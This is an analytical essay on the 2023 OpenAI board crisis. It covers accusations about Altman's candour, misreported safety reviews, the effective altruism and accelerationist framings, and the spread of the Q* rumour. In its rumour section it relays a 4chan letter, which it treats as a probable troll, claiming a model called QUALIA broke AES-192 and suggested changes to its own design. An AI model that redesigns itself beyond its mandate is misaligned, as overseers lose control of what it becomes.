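The study is better evidence that these themes existed than of how they ranked. Stanusch and Rogers do not report what share of posts treated Altman as a hero. Their close reading covered a small part of an already small collection, and they note that it is biased towards English speakers and the Global North. The X accounts belonged to people at AI organisations, often chief executives and managers. The LinkedIn search took place more than three weeks after Altman had won, when it was easy to tell the story as a hero's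 return, and LinkedIn's ranking affected which posts came up.

The study also can't show what the wider public thought, since the researchers did not survey any readers. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Musk was well known to the San Francisco Bay Area jury pool for the 2026 trial, but that fewer people knew who Altman was, even if they were familiar with ChatGPT. A jury pool is not a representative sample of the public, but this suggests that a man described as a hero on LinkedIn can still be unknown to some people who live near his office.

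### Candour

The board gave Altman's conduct as its reason for firing him, so people who told the crisis as a story about him were partly right. But they lacked the evidence to judge his conduct.

Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that Altman had withheld information and misrepresented events at the company, "in some cases outright lying to the board", Fortune reported. In remarks that Gizmodo quoted, she said he could always come up with an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for any single case, but that after years of this the four directors no longer believed him.

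Toner's most popular example was that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT on Twitter. It is memorable, and Engadget used it for the headline *OpenAI's board allegedly learned about ChatGPT launch on Twitter*. The same report mentioned as background an article criticising OpenAI's governance, which Toner and McCauley had published in The Economist two days earlier.

The ChatGPT example is weaker than it sounds. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show*, a claim-by-claim check posted online, finds that Altman appeared to accept the claim in a later interview. But he described the launch as a low-key research preview whose success OpenAI had not expected, and boards do not normally approve every product test. Toner also gave a more complicated account in later testimony. She said she first became aware of the release when an employee asked another director whether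 the board knew about it, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*, which quotes Business Insider.

Her example of the OpenAI Startup Fund is more serious, because a board needs to know about its chief executive's possible conflicts of interest, however small the sums. Toner said Altman had not told the board that he owned this investment fund, although he claimed to have no financial interest in OpenAI. Altman had given up control of the fund shortly before her interview.

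Sutskever's 2023 memo is the most detailed known statement of the case against Altman. He began the 52-page document by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever testified that the outside directors had asked him for the memo, that he thought they should dismiss Altman, and that he had been considering Altman's dismissal for at least a year. He had waited until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

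One complaint went back to the departures of 2020. According to the memo, Dario Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman had not taken a firm position. Sutskever said in the deposition that he thought Amodei's conditions were probably unfair, but that he blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them. If he is right, a struggle over who would run research preceded the split that led to Anthropic.

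A serious weakness of the memo is that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not checked several claims with the people they concerned. He wrote, for example, that Y Combinator, the start-up incubator that Altman used to run, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Murati had told him this, relating a conversation with another OpenAI executive, Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. The rumour went into a document that helped persuade the board to dismiss its chief executive. Sutskever told the lawyers that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", but also that he had not learned any facts that changed his view.

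Murati, speaking from first-hand experience, said her concern was about Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). The jury also heard a former director describe a "toxic culture of lying" (Atkins, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*). Altman disagreed with this testimony and said he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

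These witnesses are not neutral. Murati and Sutskever now run AI companies of their own, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats when Altman returned. Their accounts are not fully independent, since Sutskever relied heavily on Murati, though the outside directors also had their own experience of the fund and of ChatGPT. But the complaints predate the trial. Murati had criticised Altman's management in a September 2022 document, apparently shared with him, and Sutskever wrote his memo before the crisis. Together, the accounts are good evidence that the directors sincerely distrusted Altman and had grounds to, but weaker evidence for each particular lie.

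The trial made Altman's character the main subject again, but this time he was under suspicion. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described how Musk's lawyers had attacked Altman's credibility with testimony from former colleagues. The line that inspired the most jokes was a text from the weekend of the crisis. Altman had asked Murati whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." People who shared it in 2026 learned how frightened the executives had been, but not what the board had against him. The jury rejected Musk's suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The suit was about OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form, so the verdict does not settle why the directors dismissed Altman.

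### Governance

In their Sunday statement, the directors complained of dishonesty and also wrote that Altman's behaviour had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". At the trial Toner added that Altman had resisted oversight and manipulated the board's processes. These were governance concerns, beyond the dislike any employer may have for a dishonest manager. OpenAI's nonprofit board existed to check whether the business was serving its mission, and it depended on the chief executive for much of what it knew.

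When Altman returned, OpenAI promised an independent review. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and read more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings but not the report itself (OODA Loop, 2024), so outsiders have only the new board's account of what the lawyers concluded.

That account is not especially favorable to either side. According to OpenAI, WilmerHale found a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board. It found that the directors had acted within their "broad discretion", but in a hurry, without warning important partners, and "without a full inquiry" or a chance for Altman to respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Taylor, the new chairman, told reporters that the old board had acted in good faith but had not foreseen the instability that followed.

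"Did not mandate" means that the directors were free to keep Altman, not that they were wrong to dismiss him. Good Morning America made a much stronger claim when it reported the finding that his removal "wasn't warranted". The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) stressed the new board's confidence in its headline, but explained in the text that the old board had acted within its discretion. Someone who saw only the headline could easily have concluded that the lawyers had cleared Altman.

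The criticism of the old board's methods is well founded, and the online story's portrayal of the directors as "clumsy amateurs" was partly accurate. TheWrap's *OpenAI Leadership Shakeup as President Quits After CEO Sam Altman’s Removal* quoted the directors' announcement, which said they had reached their decision through a "deliberative review process". Sutskever testified that the process had been rushed, because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. As far as he knew, nobody had followed up the memo's suggestions of people to interview.

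The online story mostly left out the harder question of whom the directors were supposed to serve. Sutskever recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that destroying it would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner answered, in effect, that it would be consistent. The remark had appeared in the staff letter, where it sounded reckless. But a charity set up to benefit humanity can't promise that its company will survive whatever happens. Sutskever could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would be right, though he was sure these were not such circumstances.

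Sutskever testified that on the Saturday the directors also discussed a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. He was unhappy about the idea and remembered the other directors as much more supportive. He did not know which company had approached the other first. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks soon ended.

The staff decided the matter by threatening to leave. The hearts and signatures looked like a vote of confidence in Altman, and for many people they probably were, but some signed for other reasons. Sutskever testified that he was trying to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she feared her colleagues would otherwise move to Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. Many employees also owned valuable stakes in the company. Counting signatures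 can't separate these motives, and it is even less useful for judging whether Altman had misled the board, since the signatories complained that they had seen no evidence either way.

### Safety

According to OpenAI's summary, WilmerHale found that Altman's dismissal "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. 9to5Mac (2024) observed that this ruled out several popular theories without explaining why trust had broken down. The finding is strong evidence against the idea that the directors had discovered a dangerous model and were trying to stop it.

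But the directors' distrust of Altman was partly about safety. Toner said on the podcast that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given them inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes, which made it practically impossible for the board to know how well those processes were working. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever had warned that Altman paid too little attention to the risks of AI. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, another warning sign for the board was Microsoft's test deployment of GPT-4 in its search engine in India before an internal safety board had reviewed the model.

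Murati gave the most specific example. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman once told her, incorrectly, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by the internal safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no. Sutskever's memo had a section on what seems to be the same episode, involving GPT-4 Turbo, and he had again relied on Murati for it. He admitted in the deposition that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review, or whether Altman had wanted it to.

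WilmerHale's finding and this testimony can both be true. A director who learns that the chief executive has misreported a safety review may lose trust in him without thinking the model is dangerous. A lawyer might reasonably call that a problem of candour, but it is also a safety problem for the public, because a review protects nobody if managers can skip it without the board finding out.

Calling the crisis a safety revolt would still be an exaggeration. Murati described her own concerns as "completely management related". The available evidence does not show the directors asking for longer tests or trying to hold back a particular model. The closest thing to a larger fear appears in Murati's texts to Altman during the crisis. She told him that the directors did not care if everyone quit and simply did not want his "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence). She was summarizing their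 view in the middle of the night, just after they had dismissed him.

On 17 November, the directors could have mentioned the safety reviews without revealing how any model worked. That one example might not have kept their decision from being reversed, but it would have given people on X something to argue about besides Altman's resemblance to Steve Jobs.

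## November 2023 onwards: the dispute told as a conflict of ideologies

Within days of Sam Altman's dismissal, many people had concluded that effective altruists on the board had fired him to slow down AI. Vinod Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, blamed the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" in Khosla Ventures' *OpenAI’s Board Set Back the Promise of Artificial Intelligence*. Three days after the dismissal, *OpenAI’s crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) compared it with the collapse a year earlier of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been a major donor to the movement and had by then been convicted of fraud.

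### Where the labels come from

"Effective altruist" began as a self-description. The philosopher William MacAskill writes in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that seventeen people chose the term "effective altruism" on 3 December 2011, while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism. He wants a definition that people with many different moral views can endorse, so the label can cover both a donor who cares only about global poverty and a researcher who works only on AI.

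"Longtermist" is a narrower term, and some philosophers and donors use it for themselves. Critics often apply it to anyone who talks about human extinction, but a person can worry about a catastrophe in the next ten years purely out of concern for people alive today.

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is also a name its supporters use for themselves. In May 2022 a Twitter user called Beff Jezos, whom Forbes later identified as Guillaume Verdon, announced the movement in what he admits was a bit of a "shitpost". The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* describes the name as a jab at EA. In a March 2023 Twitter audio discussion transcribed by diyhpl.us (2023), Jezos recalled that he and his friends "started ripping on EAs and AI safety" and bonded over it. Some supporters, including well-known investors, have since added "e/acc" to their display names.

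The movement does have a doctrine. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from July 2022, starts by claiming that physics favours arrangements of matter that capture and use more energy. It gives life, intelligence and capitalism as examples, and concludes that people should help the process along and follow the "will of the universe". The argument is weak because a process can be likely without being good. One reader replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because the universe would prefer to recycle her nutrients.

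The notes also contain a better argument, which doesn't depend on the physics. It is that regulators rely on simple models of a society too complex to predict, and that their rules reduce the variety of experiments people could learn from. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that e/acc has blind faith in markets to guide technology. An accelerationist could reply that governments also make mistakes. Which mistakes are worse probably depends on whether people can reverse them.

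"Decel", short for "decelerationist", is e/acc's insult for people it considers too cautious. "Doomer" is also mostly an insult, although TechTarget reports that a few people use it for themselves. Accelerationists use the word, and according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), some AI ethics researchers also used it for people who signed the 2023 open letters about the dangers of advanced AI.

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined "TESCREAL" in 2023. *TESCREAL*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, lists the ideologies the acronym covers: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that this group of ideologies motivates much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence, and that it has its roots in twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. They think that racism and other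 discriminatory attitudes remain widespread among the people making this effort, and that these people use the language of "safety" to evade accountability. "TESCREAL" is a critics' label that few of the people it covers would choose.

*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) reports the objection that TESCREAL lumps together quite distinct ideas. It adds that even critics who use the term admit that nobody knows how far AI developers endorse these ideologies. The history of the ideologies may also matter less than Gebru and Torres suggest. They recommend that researchers build systems for defined tasks, for which safety protocols can be developed, and someone could accept this for engineering reasons without accepting their argument about eugenics.

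### Did effective altruism cause the firing?

The ideological explanation has three steps:

1. Some of the directors who fired Altman had ties to effective altruism.
2. Effective altruism gives great weight to existential risk from AI.
3. Therefore, the directors fired him to slow AI down.

Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) made the most detailed case for the first step. It reported that Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo had "deep ties" to EA and that Ilya Sutskever's views on AI were sympathetic to it. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and McCauley was on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main institutions. Before the crisis, OpenAI had told a journalist that "none of our board members are effective altruists", but Toner's and McCauley's roles made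 that hard to believe.

The evidence about the other two, D'Angelo and Sutskever, is much weaker. D'Angelo had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, was a director of his software company, and was said to share some of EA's concerns about AI. Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?* searched the EA Forum and found 87 mentions of Toner and 24 of McCauley, but none of D'Angelo. None of the long-time effective altruists its writer asked thought D'Angelo was one. Sutskever worried about superintelligent machines, but Obsolete pointed out that Alan Turing had too. The first step is therefore true of two directors, who could not have dismissed the chief executive without the others on a board of six.

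The second step is true of a large part of the movement. Semafor describes how effective altruists focused mainly on global poverty and animal welfare before AI became a central concern. But Altman, whom the directors fired, also took the risk seriously. In May 2023 he had signed a public statement about the risk of extinction from AI, as had leaders at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

The third step does not follow from the other two, because it also requires that the directors acted on their fear of AI and expected Altman's removal to slow its development. WilmerHale's review found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development did not cause the removal. The directors first chose Mira Murati to replace Altman, which would be an odd choice if they wanted fewer products, since she had overseen OpenAI's. Sutskever and Murati also accused Altman of dishonesty, so the complaint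 did not come only from effective altruists.

The directors' talks about merging with Anthropic fit the ideological explanation better, because Anthropic had many links to EA. But these talks took place after the firing, when the directors were looking for a way out of the crisis.

McCauley's testimony supports a more modest version of the ideological explanation. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit was really overseeing the business, just as the stakes for AI safety were about to rise. Someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic has more reason to mind when the chief executive misleads them about it. EA may therefore help explain why Toner and McCauley cared so much about Altman's honesty. But it isn't needed to explain D'Angelo's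 vote, and caring about honesty is different from wanting to slow AI down.

Mowshowitz went further in *OpenAI #12*, concluding that Altman's conduct merited the firing. He rejected the story that the firing was about EA or AI safety, except as part of Altman's own motives. There is some support for looking at the motives of Altman's side, since the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed shortly before the firing whether the company needed to get rid of its EA associations.

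Semafor also questioned effective altruists' competence. Its reporter wrote that they seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms" and that the movement was cut off from practical expertise. The board did handle the dismissal badly, and Sutskever later called the board inexperienced. But Obsolete replied that half of the people who fired Altman held senior positions at multibillion-dollar companies they had co-founded. Inexperience at running a board is also common enough that a philosophy isn't needed to explain it. Obsolete also noted that Semafor's article had discussed Bankman-Fried's part in EA without disclosing that he had put $10 million into Semafor.

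The same article began with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major EA donor, who said the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". Semafor presented this as doubt about running companies on EA principles. But Tallinn concluded that the world should not rely on such schemes to work as intended, which readers could just as easily take as an argument for laws.

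People who disliked the outcome also described the dispute as a conflict of ideologies. Scientific American's *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* called Altman's return "a resounding victory for 'effective accelerationists'". Accelerationists were certainly pleased, but the firing had also derailed a sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and an employee could want that sale to go ahead whatever they thought of accelerationism.

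### People outside the two camps

Gebru fits neither side in a story about EA against e/acc. She called e/acc's supporters "absolutely bonkers" on Twitter, and she also opposes EA. She and many other AI ethics researchers work mainly on harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Some ethics researchers criticised the letter for drawing attention away from present dangers to speculative ones, though they did not support accelerationism.

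Bristow and colleagues warn against replacing one pair of camps with another, "ethics" and "safety". They think an important underlying disagreement is over how likely AI is to escape human control. Many people on both sides distrust the companies' commitment to responsibility and support the same regulations. Still, some evidence suggests that the two groups seldom work together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of co-author links joined people in the same category. But the categories are blurred. The study sorted papers by keywords, and 51% of researchers with at least two papers had work that combined terms from both fields. It also covers only co-authorship, so it can't show how these researchers treat each other on social media.

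The two-camp story also leaves out people and companies that want both fast development and rules. Anthropic builds some of the most capable models, has supported a California safety law, and backed the Trump administration's plan for AI. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, calls himself a techno-optimist and proposes "d/acc", which would speed up defensive technologies in particular. David Sacks later drew wide attention to a list of donors behind the campaign against AI, and Buterin is on it.

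Even e/acc is less uniform than its slogans suggest. TechTarget reports that accelerationists care little about short-term or long-term risks, but Bayeslord, another of the movement's pseudonymous founders, has insisted that they want people to work on making AI reliable. The founders may be more careful than their followers. The 2022 notes criticise the "anti-AGI factions of EA", which implies that EA has other factions. In the Fortune article *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike*, Roytburg (2025) describes some EA-aligned organisations that want strict regulation or a pause, and others, such as Open Philanthropy, that pay for technical research, including at OpenAI and Anthropic.

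### How hostile the camps are on Reddit

No study seems to have counted how often people on social media use "EA", "doomer" or "decel" to explain disputes at AI companies. The closest measurement is of a related conflict. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 931,640 Reddit posts from November 2022 to June 2026. They compared 21 communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI with four that discuss it more generally, such as r/ChatGPT. They removed deleted and very short posts and used a language model to label the rest as toxic or not, after checking such models against 766 posts labelled by three people. "Toxic" meant rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone likely to leave the discussion.

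In the communities devoted to the conflict, 30.0% of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4% in the general communities. About two thirds of toxic posts in the general communities attacked AI systems and companies, while about two thirds of those in the pro-AI communities attacked people who oppose AI.

This fits the worry that an argument between camps turns into an argument about the people in them, but it does not show that camps cause hostility. Angry people may be more likely to join a forum called r/FuckAI. Many of the communities are also mainly about AI-generated art, which has little to do with OpenAI's board. Like other divisions into two camps, the grouping lumps together people with different concerns. It counts both r/AIDangers and r/aislop as anti-AI, although the first is for people who fear dangerous machines and the second is for people who are tired of bad AI-generated images.

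### David Sacks and the "doomer industrial complex"

By 2025 the ideological explanation had reached the White House. In October that year, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when a company shapes rules to suit itself. Sacks blamed Anthropic for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had updated its views because of its work with start-ups and that it supported a federal standard. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* found little evidence that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the state laws. OpenAI had also said it was "pleased" with California's law.

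In November Sacks made a broader charge, writing that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by EA billionaires had produced public distrust of AI. Roytburg reports that Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of AI or a halt to advanced systems. Weiss-Blatt traced much of their money to a few donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She put the total at more than $1 billion and called the movement "top down" rather than grassroots. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

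A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, which Weiss-Blatt named as by far the largest donor, said that technology had greatly improved human well-being, that AI had enormous potential but posed "some unprecedented risks", and that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view. In the reply Fortune quoted, the spokesperson did not dispute the sum.

The money is therefore the best-supported part of the charge. Sacks's further claim, that it created the public's distrust, is much weaker. The $1 billion includes money for studying and reducing the risk, so the total does not measure spending on publicity. Comparing China with the United States cannot isolate the effect of EA donations, because the two countries also differ in their media, politics and experience of technology. A better test would compare otherwise similar people who had and had not seen the funded material.

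Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Fortune that most people's fears about AI concern cheating, bias and job losses, which are not what the billionaires talk about. If he is right, the donors have paid to promote a fear that most people don't share. He also said that wealthy people's support for an idea "isn't an argument against it".

Sacks's own firm, Craft Ventures, led or secured investment in AI companies, although he and the firm say they have sold large parts of their AI holdings. These interests are a reason to check his claims, but they don't refute them, just as Moskovitz's donations don't refute the case for regulation. People made similar claims about funding after Jacob Coxon's resignation post in September 2026.

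### Anthropic's distance from effective altruism

Anthropic has faced the opposite complaint, that it plays down its ties to EA. In 2025 its president, Daniela Amodei, told Wired that she did not identify with the term and had the impression it was a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, said she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was not a theme of the organisation.

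People on Twitter, many of them effective altruists, found this bizarre. Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky, had co-founded Open Philanthropy and joined Anthropic that January. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, was among the first to sign the pledge of Giving What We Can, an EA organisation whose members promise to give away part of their income. Moskovitz, Tallinn and Bankman-Fried had invested early. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, then included the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

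None of this proves that Daniela Amodei is an effective altruist. She is the best authority on how she identifies, and her husband's career is not evidence of her opinions. But the impression that EA has little to do with the company is harder to defend. In the online argument that followed, an employee who identifies with the movement described the company more convincingly, saying that Anthropic is far more influenced by EA than almost any other large company, but far less than an actual EA organisation. The employee also sympathised with people whom a journalist had quoted selectively and with little context.

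After FTX and the OpenAI crisis, Anthropic had an obvious reason to avoid the effective altruist label. The attempt seems to have backfired, because it led critics to question the company's candour as well as its ideology. Effective altruists also have a financial interest in Anthropic, since its founders have reportedly pledged to donate 80% of their shares and EA causes could receive much of that money. This interest is relevant when an EA organisation compares Anthropic favourably with OpenAI.

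### What an affiliation can tell a reader

Shared beliefs and funding affect whom an organisation hires, which problems its researchers study and whose advice it trusts. Semafor's reporter found that EA-linked groups worried about AI-assisted bioterrorism but rarely drew on existing expertise in biosecurity. Agreement among twenty institutes with the same donor is weaker evidence than agreement among twenty with different donors, because the shared donor may have chosen them for their views.

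This applies to companies and investors as well. According to Bristow and colleagues, talk of existential risk can help an AI company by making its product sound powerful, attracting staff and investment, and perhaps leading to rules that burden smaller competitors. Venture capitalists who call such talk hysterical often own shares in companies that regulation would slow down. An account that mentions only one side's financial interests is misleading, even if its figures are correct.

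But many people join EA because they already worry about AI, so their membership may be a result of that worry rather than its cause. An affiliation matters most when readers have to take someone's word for something, such as what Altman said in a private meeting, and much less when other people can check the claim.

The label "effective altruist" doesn't reliably predict which side someone will take. Some effective altruists have funded Anthropic or work there, and others are among its strongest opponents.

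## The Q* rumour and how it spread, 2023 to 2024

People who believed that OpenAI's directors had fired Sam Altman to slow down AI could not say what had alarmed the directors. Reuters published a possible explanation on 22 November 2023, the day after the board agreed to take him back. *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023) reported that several researchers had written to the directors before the firing about a discovery that they said could threaten humanity.

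### The report and the denials

Reuters relied on two anonymous sources, who described the letter as one factor in a longer list of grievances. Its reporters had not seen the letter, the researchers who supposedly wrote it did not reply, and the sources did not specify the danger. One source said some people at OpenAI thought a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star") might be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). Reuters could not verify the source's claim that Q*, given a great deal of computing power, could solve certain mathematical problems at the level of grade-school students.

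Researchers had good reason to be excited about a system that could solve school maths problems, even if that sounds like a poor reason to fear for humanity. The language models of 2023 worked by predicting the next word, and their answers to the same question could vary widely. A maths problem has one right answer, so a system that reliably finds it may be doing something closer to reasoning. A computer can also check the answer, which lets developers reward a model for correct solutions over a huge number of attempts. The source said the results made researchers very optimistic about what Q* would do later.

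Other reporters soon contradicted the claim about the letter. 9to5Mac quoted The Verge, whose source said that the board never received the letter and that research progress played no role in the firing. AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023) summarised a story in The Messenger, in which two people familiar with the board's thinking agreed and added that it was not clear anyone had written a letter. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reported that the board had received no formal communication about Q*. These outlets may have shared sources, so the denials may not be independent.

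They are also consistent with part of the story being true, since researchers can worry about a project without writing to the board. Platformer quoted a report by The Information that Q* had raised concerns among some staff about whether OpenAI had proper safeguards for selling such advanced models. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the researchers' concerns had not caused the board's actions, but did not deny that they had concerns.

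### From school maths to human-level AI

The story changed as other outlets repeated it. Reuters had two accounts of a message Mira Murati sent to staff. One source said it acknowledged Q* and a letter to the board, while a spokesperson said it only alerted staff to certain media stories without commenting on their accuracy. In an article mainly about the denials, IBTimes UK wrote that Murati had told staff the letter led to Altman's dismissal, and that the board had reportedly fired him to stop him releasing a "humanity-threatening AI model". Reuters had reported neither claim. TweakTown wrote that OpenAI had "announced" Q*, though the company had made no public announcement about it. Its article was about Elon Musk, who had called the news "extremely concerning" on X and then made a pun on the QAnon conspiracy theory.

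The psychologists Gordon Allport and Leo Postman studied this kind of change in the 1940s by having one person describe a picture to a second, who repeated the description to a third, and so on. According to the sociologist Tamotsu Shibutani's encyclopedia entry *Rumor*, the accounts became shorter, kept a few striking details, and moved closer to what the tellers already assumed. With Q*, the "longer list of grievances" disappeared, the threat to humanity stayed, and the result suited people who already thought that fear of AI explained the firing. But bad memory can't be the main cause here, because anyone on X could reread the Reuters story.

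The Reuters story also encouraged the inference. It ended with Altman telling a summit that in the previous couple of weeks he had been in the room as OpenAI pushed "the veil of ignorance back". The next sentence was "A day later, the board fired Altman." Both facts were correct, but putting them together suggested a connection for which the article had little evidence.

People found further support for the rumour in older posts. In September an anonymous X account called Jimmy Apples had written that "AGI has been achieved internally", and in October it had described a "vibe shift" at OpenAI. WinBuzzer (2023) cited both posts and credited the account with an excellent record of predicting developments in AI. That record means little unless someone also counts the failed predictions, and one as vague as a "vibe shift" could hardly be proved wrong. Nothing Reuters had reported about Q* came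 close to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which was autonomous systems that surpass humans in most economically valuable tasks.

The newsletter Synthedia observed that the story also contained a favourite element of both "AI doomers" and "AI boomers", although almost nobody had seen any evidence. Readers could treat Q* as a warning or as good news, depending on whether they feared or wanted advanced AI.

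### "What did Ilya see?"

On Thursday 23 November the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had ridiculed "doomers", asked on X, "Seriously though — what did Ilya see?" He meant Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman and then publicly regretted it. Musk agreed that something had "scared Ilya enough to want to fire Sam" and asked what it was. *Elon Musk warns ‘something scared’ OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever* (Mollman, 2023) reports the exchange. The phrase spread far beyond that thread and later became the title of a book chapter by Manning, *What did Ilya see?*

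The question "What did Ilya see?" assumes that Sutskever saw some particular thing, and most people who repeated it imagined that it was an AI system. His memo to the directors gives a more mundane answer. It accused Sam Altman of lying and mismanagement, and relied heavily on screenshots from Mira Murati.

The question was still reasonable in November 2023, because the memo was not yet public. Musk had also written that, given the risks of advanced AI, people should know why the board had taken "such drastic action". But he also answered "Exactly" to someone who speculated about a hidden "bombshell variable", which encouraged people to expect one dramatic secret.

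### Two unverified letters and one "unfortunate leak"

Two documents seemed to supply the missing evidence. One was a letter, purportedly from OpenAI staff, that appeared briefly on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It accused Altman and Greg Brockman of "a disturbing pattern of deceit and manipulation" in their pursuit of AGI but gave few specifics. Musk posted a link and wrote, "These seem like concerns worth investigating." Platformer reported that the board had never received this letter either.

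The GitHub letter's resemblance to Sutskever's memo, which alleged a "consistent pattern of lying", is weak evidence that the letter was genuine. The board had already announced that Altman was "not consistently candid", and a forger could have worked from that statement.

The other document was a redacted letter from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for trolling. Supposedly written by an insider, it described a system called QUALIA. According to Today in the Markets, the letter claimed that the model could break AES-192, a version of a widely used encryption standard. Turing Church's *The OpenAI drama* added that the model had supposedly suggested changes to its own design, which the blog's writer saw as a possible step towards runaway self-improvement. He did not know how much of this, if any, was true. The letter looked informed because it mentioned Tundra, a real project in which students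 had worked with the US National Security Agency on codebreaking, but a published document already described the project.

WinBuzzer said most people thought the 4chan letter was a troll's work, but left open the possibility that it was real because Meta's Llama model had also leaked on 4chan. The comparison tells us little, because anyone could confirm the Llama leak by downloading and running the model, and the letter couldn't be tested that way.

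At the end of November, Alex Heath of The Verge asked Altman what Q* was. Altman replied that he had "no particular comment on that unfortunate leak". The Decoder took this as indirect confirmation that the project existed, since he could have said that the story was made up, and that seems right. But the writer at Turing Church wondered whether he meant the 4chan letter, which would have suggested that the encryption claims were genuine too. Heath had asked about Q* in general, so Altman's answer does not support any particular document. Futurism reported that he again declined to explain Q* in a later interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman.

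### Importance multiplied by ambiguity

Allport and Postman also proposed a formula for how much rumour to expect:

R ∼ i × a

R is the amount of rumour in circulation, i is how important the subject is to the people concerned, and a is how ambiguous the evidence about it is. They multiplied i by a because they thought rumour needs both importance and ambiguity. People do not speculate much about a mystery they don't care about, or about an important matter when they already know the answer.

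The stakes and the uncertainty were both high in November 2023. OpenAI made the best-known AI product in the world, its staff stood to gain from a lucrative share sale, and some readers thought human survival was at stake. The board had accused Altman of a lack of candour without giving an example, and even Emmett Shear, its second interim chief executive, reportedly could not get its detailed reasons in writing. *Rumors Have Rules*, in Issues in Science and Technology, notes that rumours often emerge when official information is delayed, and OpenAI's directors said little for months.

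The formula is a useful rule of thumb but not a measured law. Allport and Postman adapted it from earlier work, and Shibutani writes that nobody has demonstrated the exact relationship. Neither importance nor ambiguity has an agreed unit, so the result of multiplying them depends on the scale chosen. If one event scores 4 for both on a scale from 1 to 5 and another scores 2 for both, the products are 16 and 4, and the formula predicts four times as much rumour about the first event. If the same scale is numbered from 0 to 4, the products become 9 and 1, and the formula predicts nine times as much. The two factors can also affect each other. The OpenAI directors' silence made some people think that the hidden reason must be very important.

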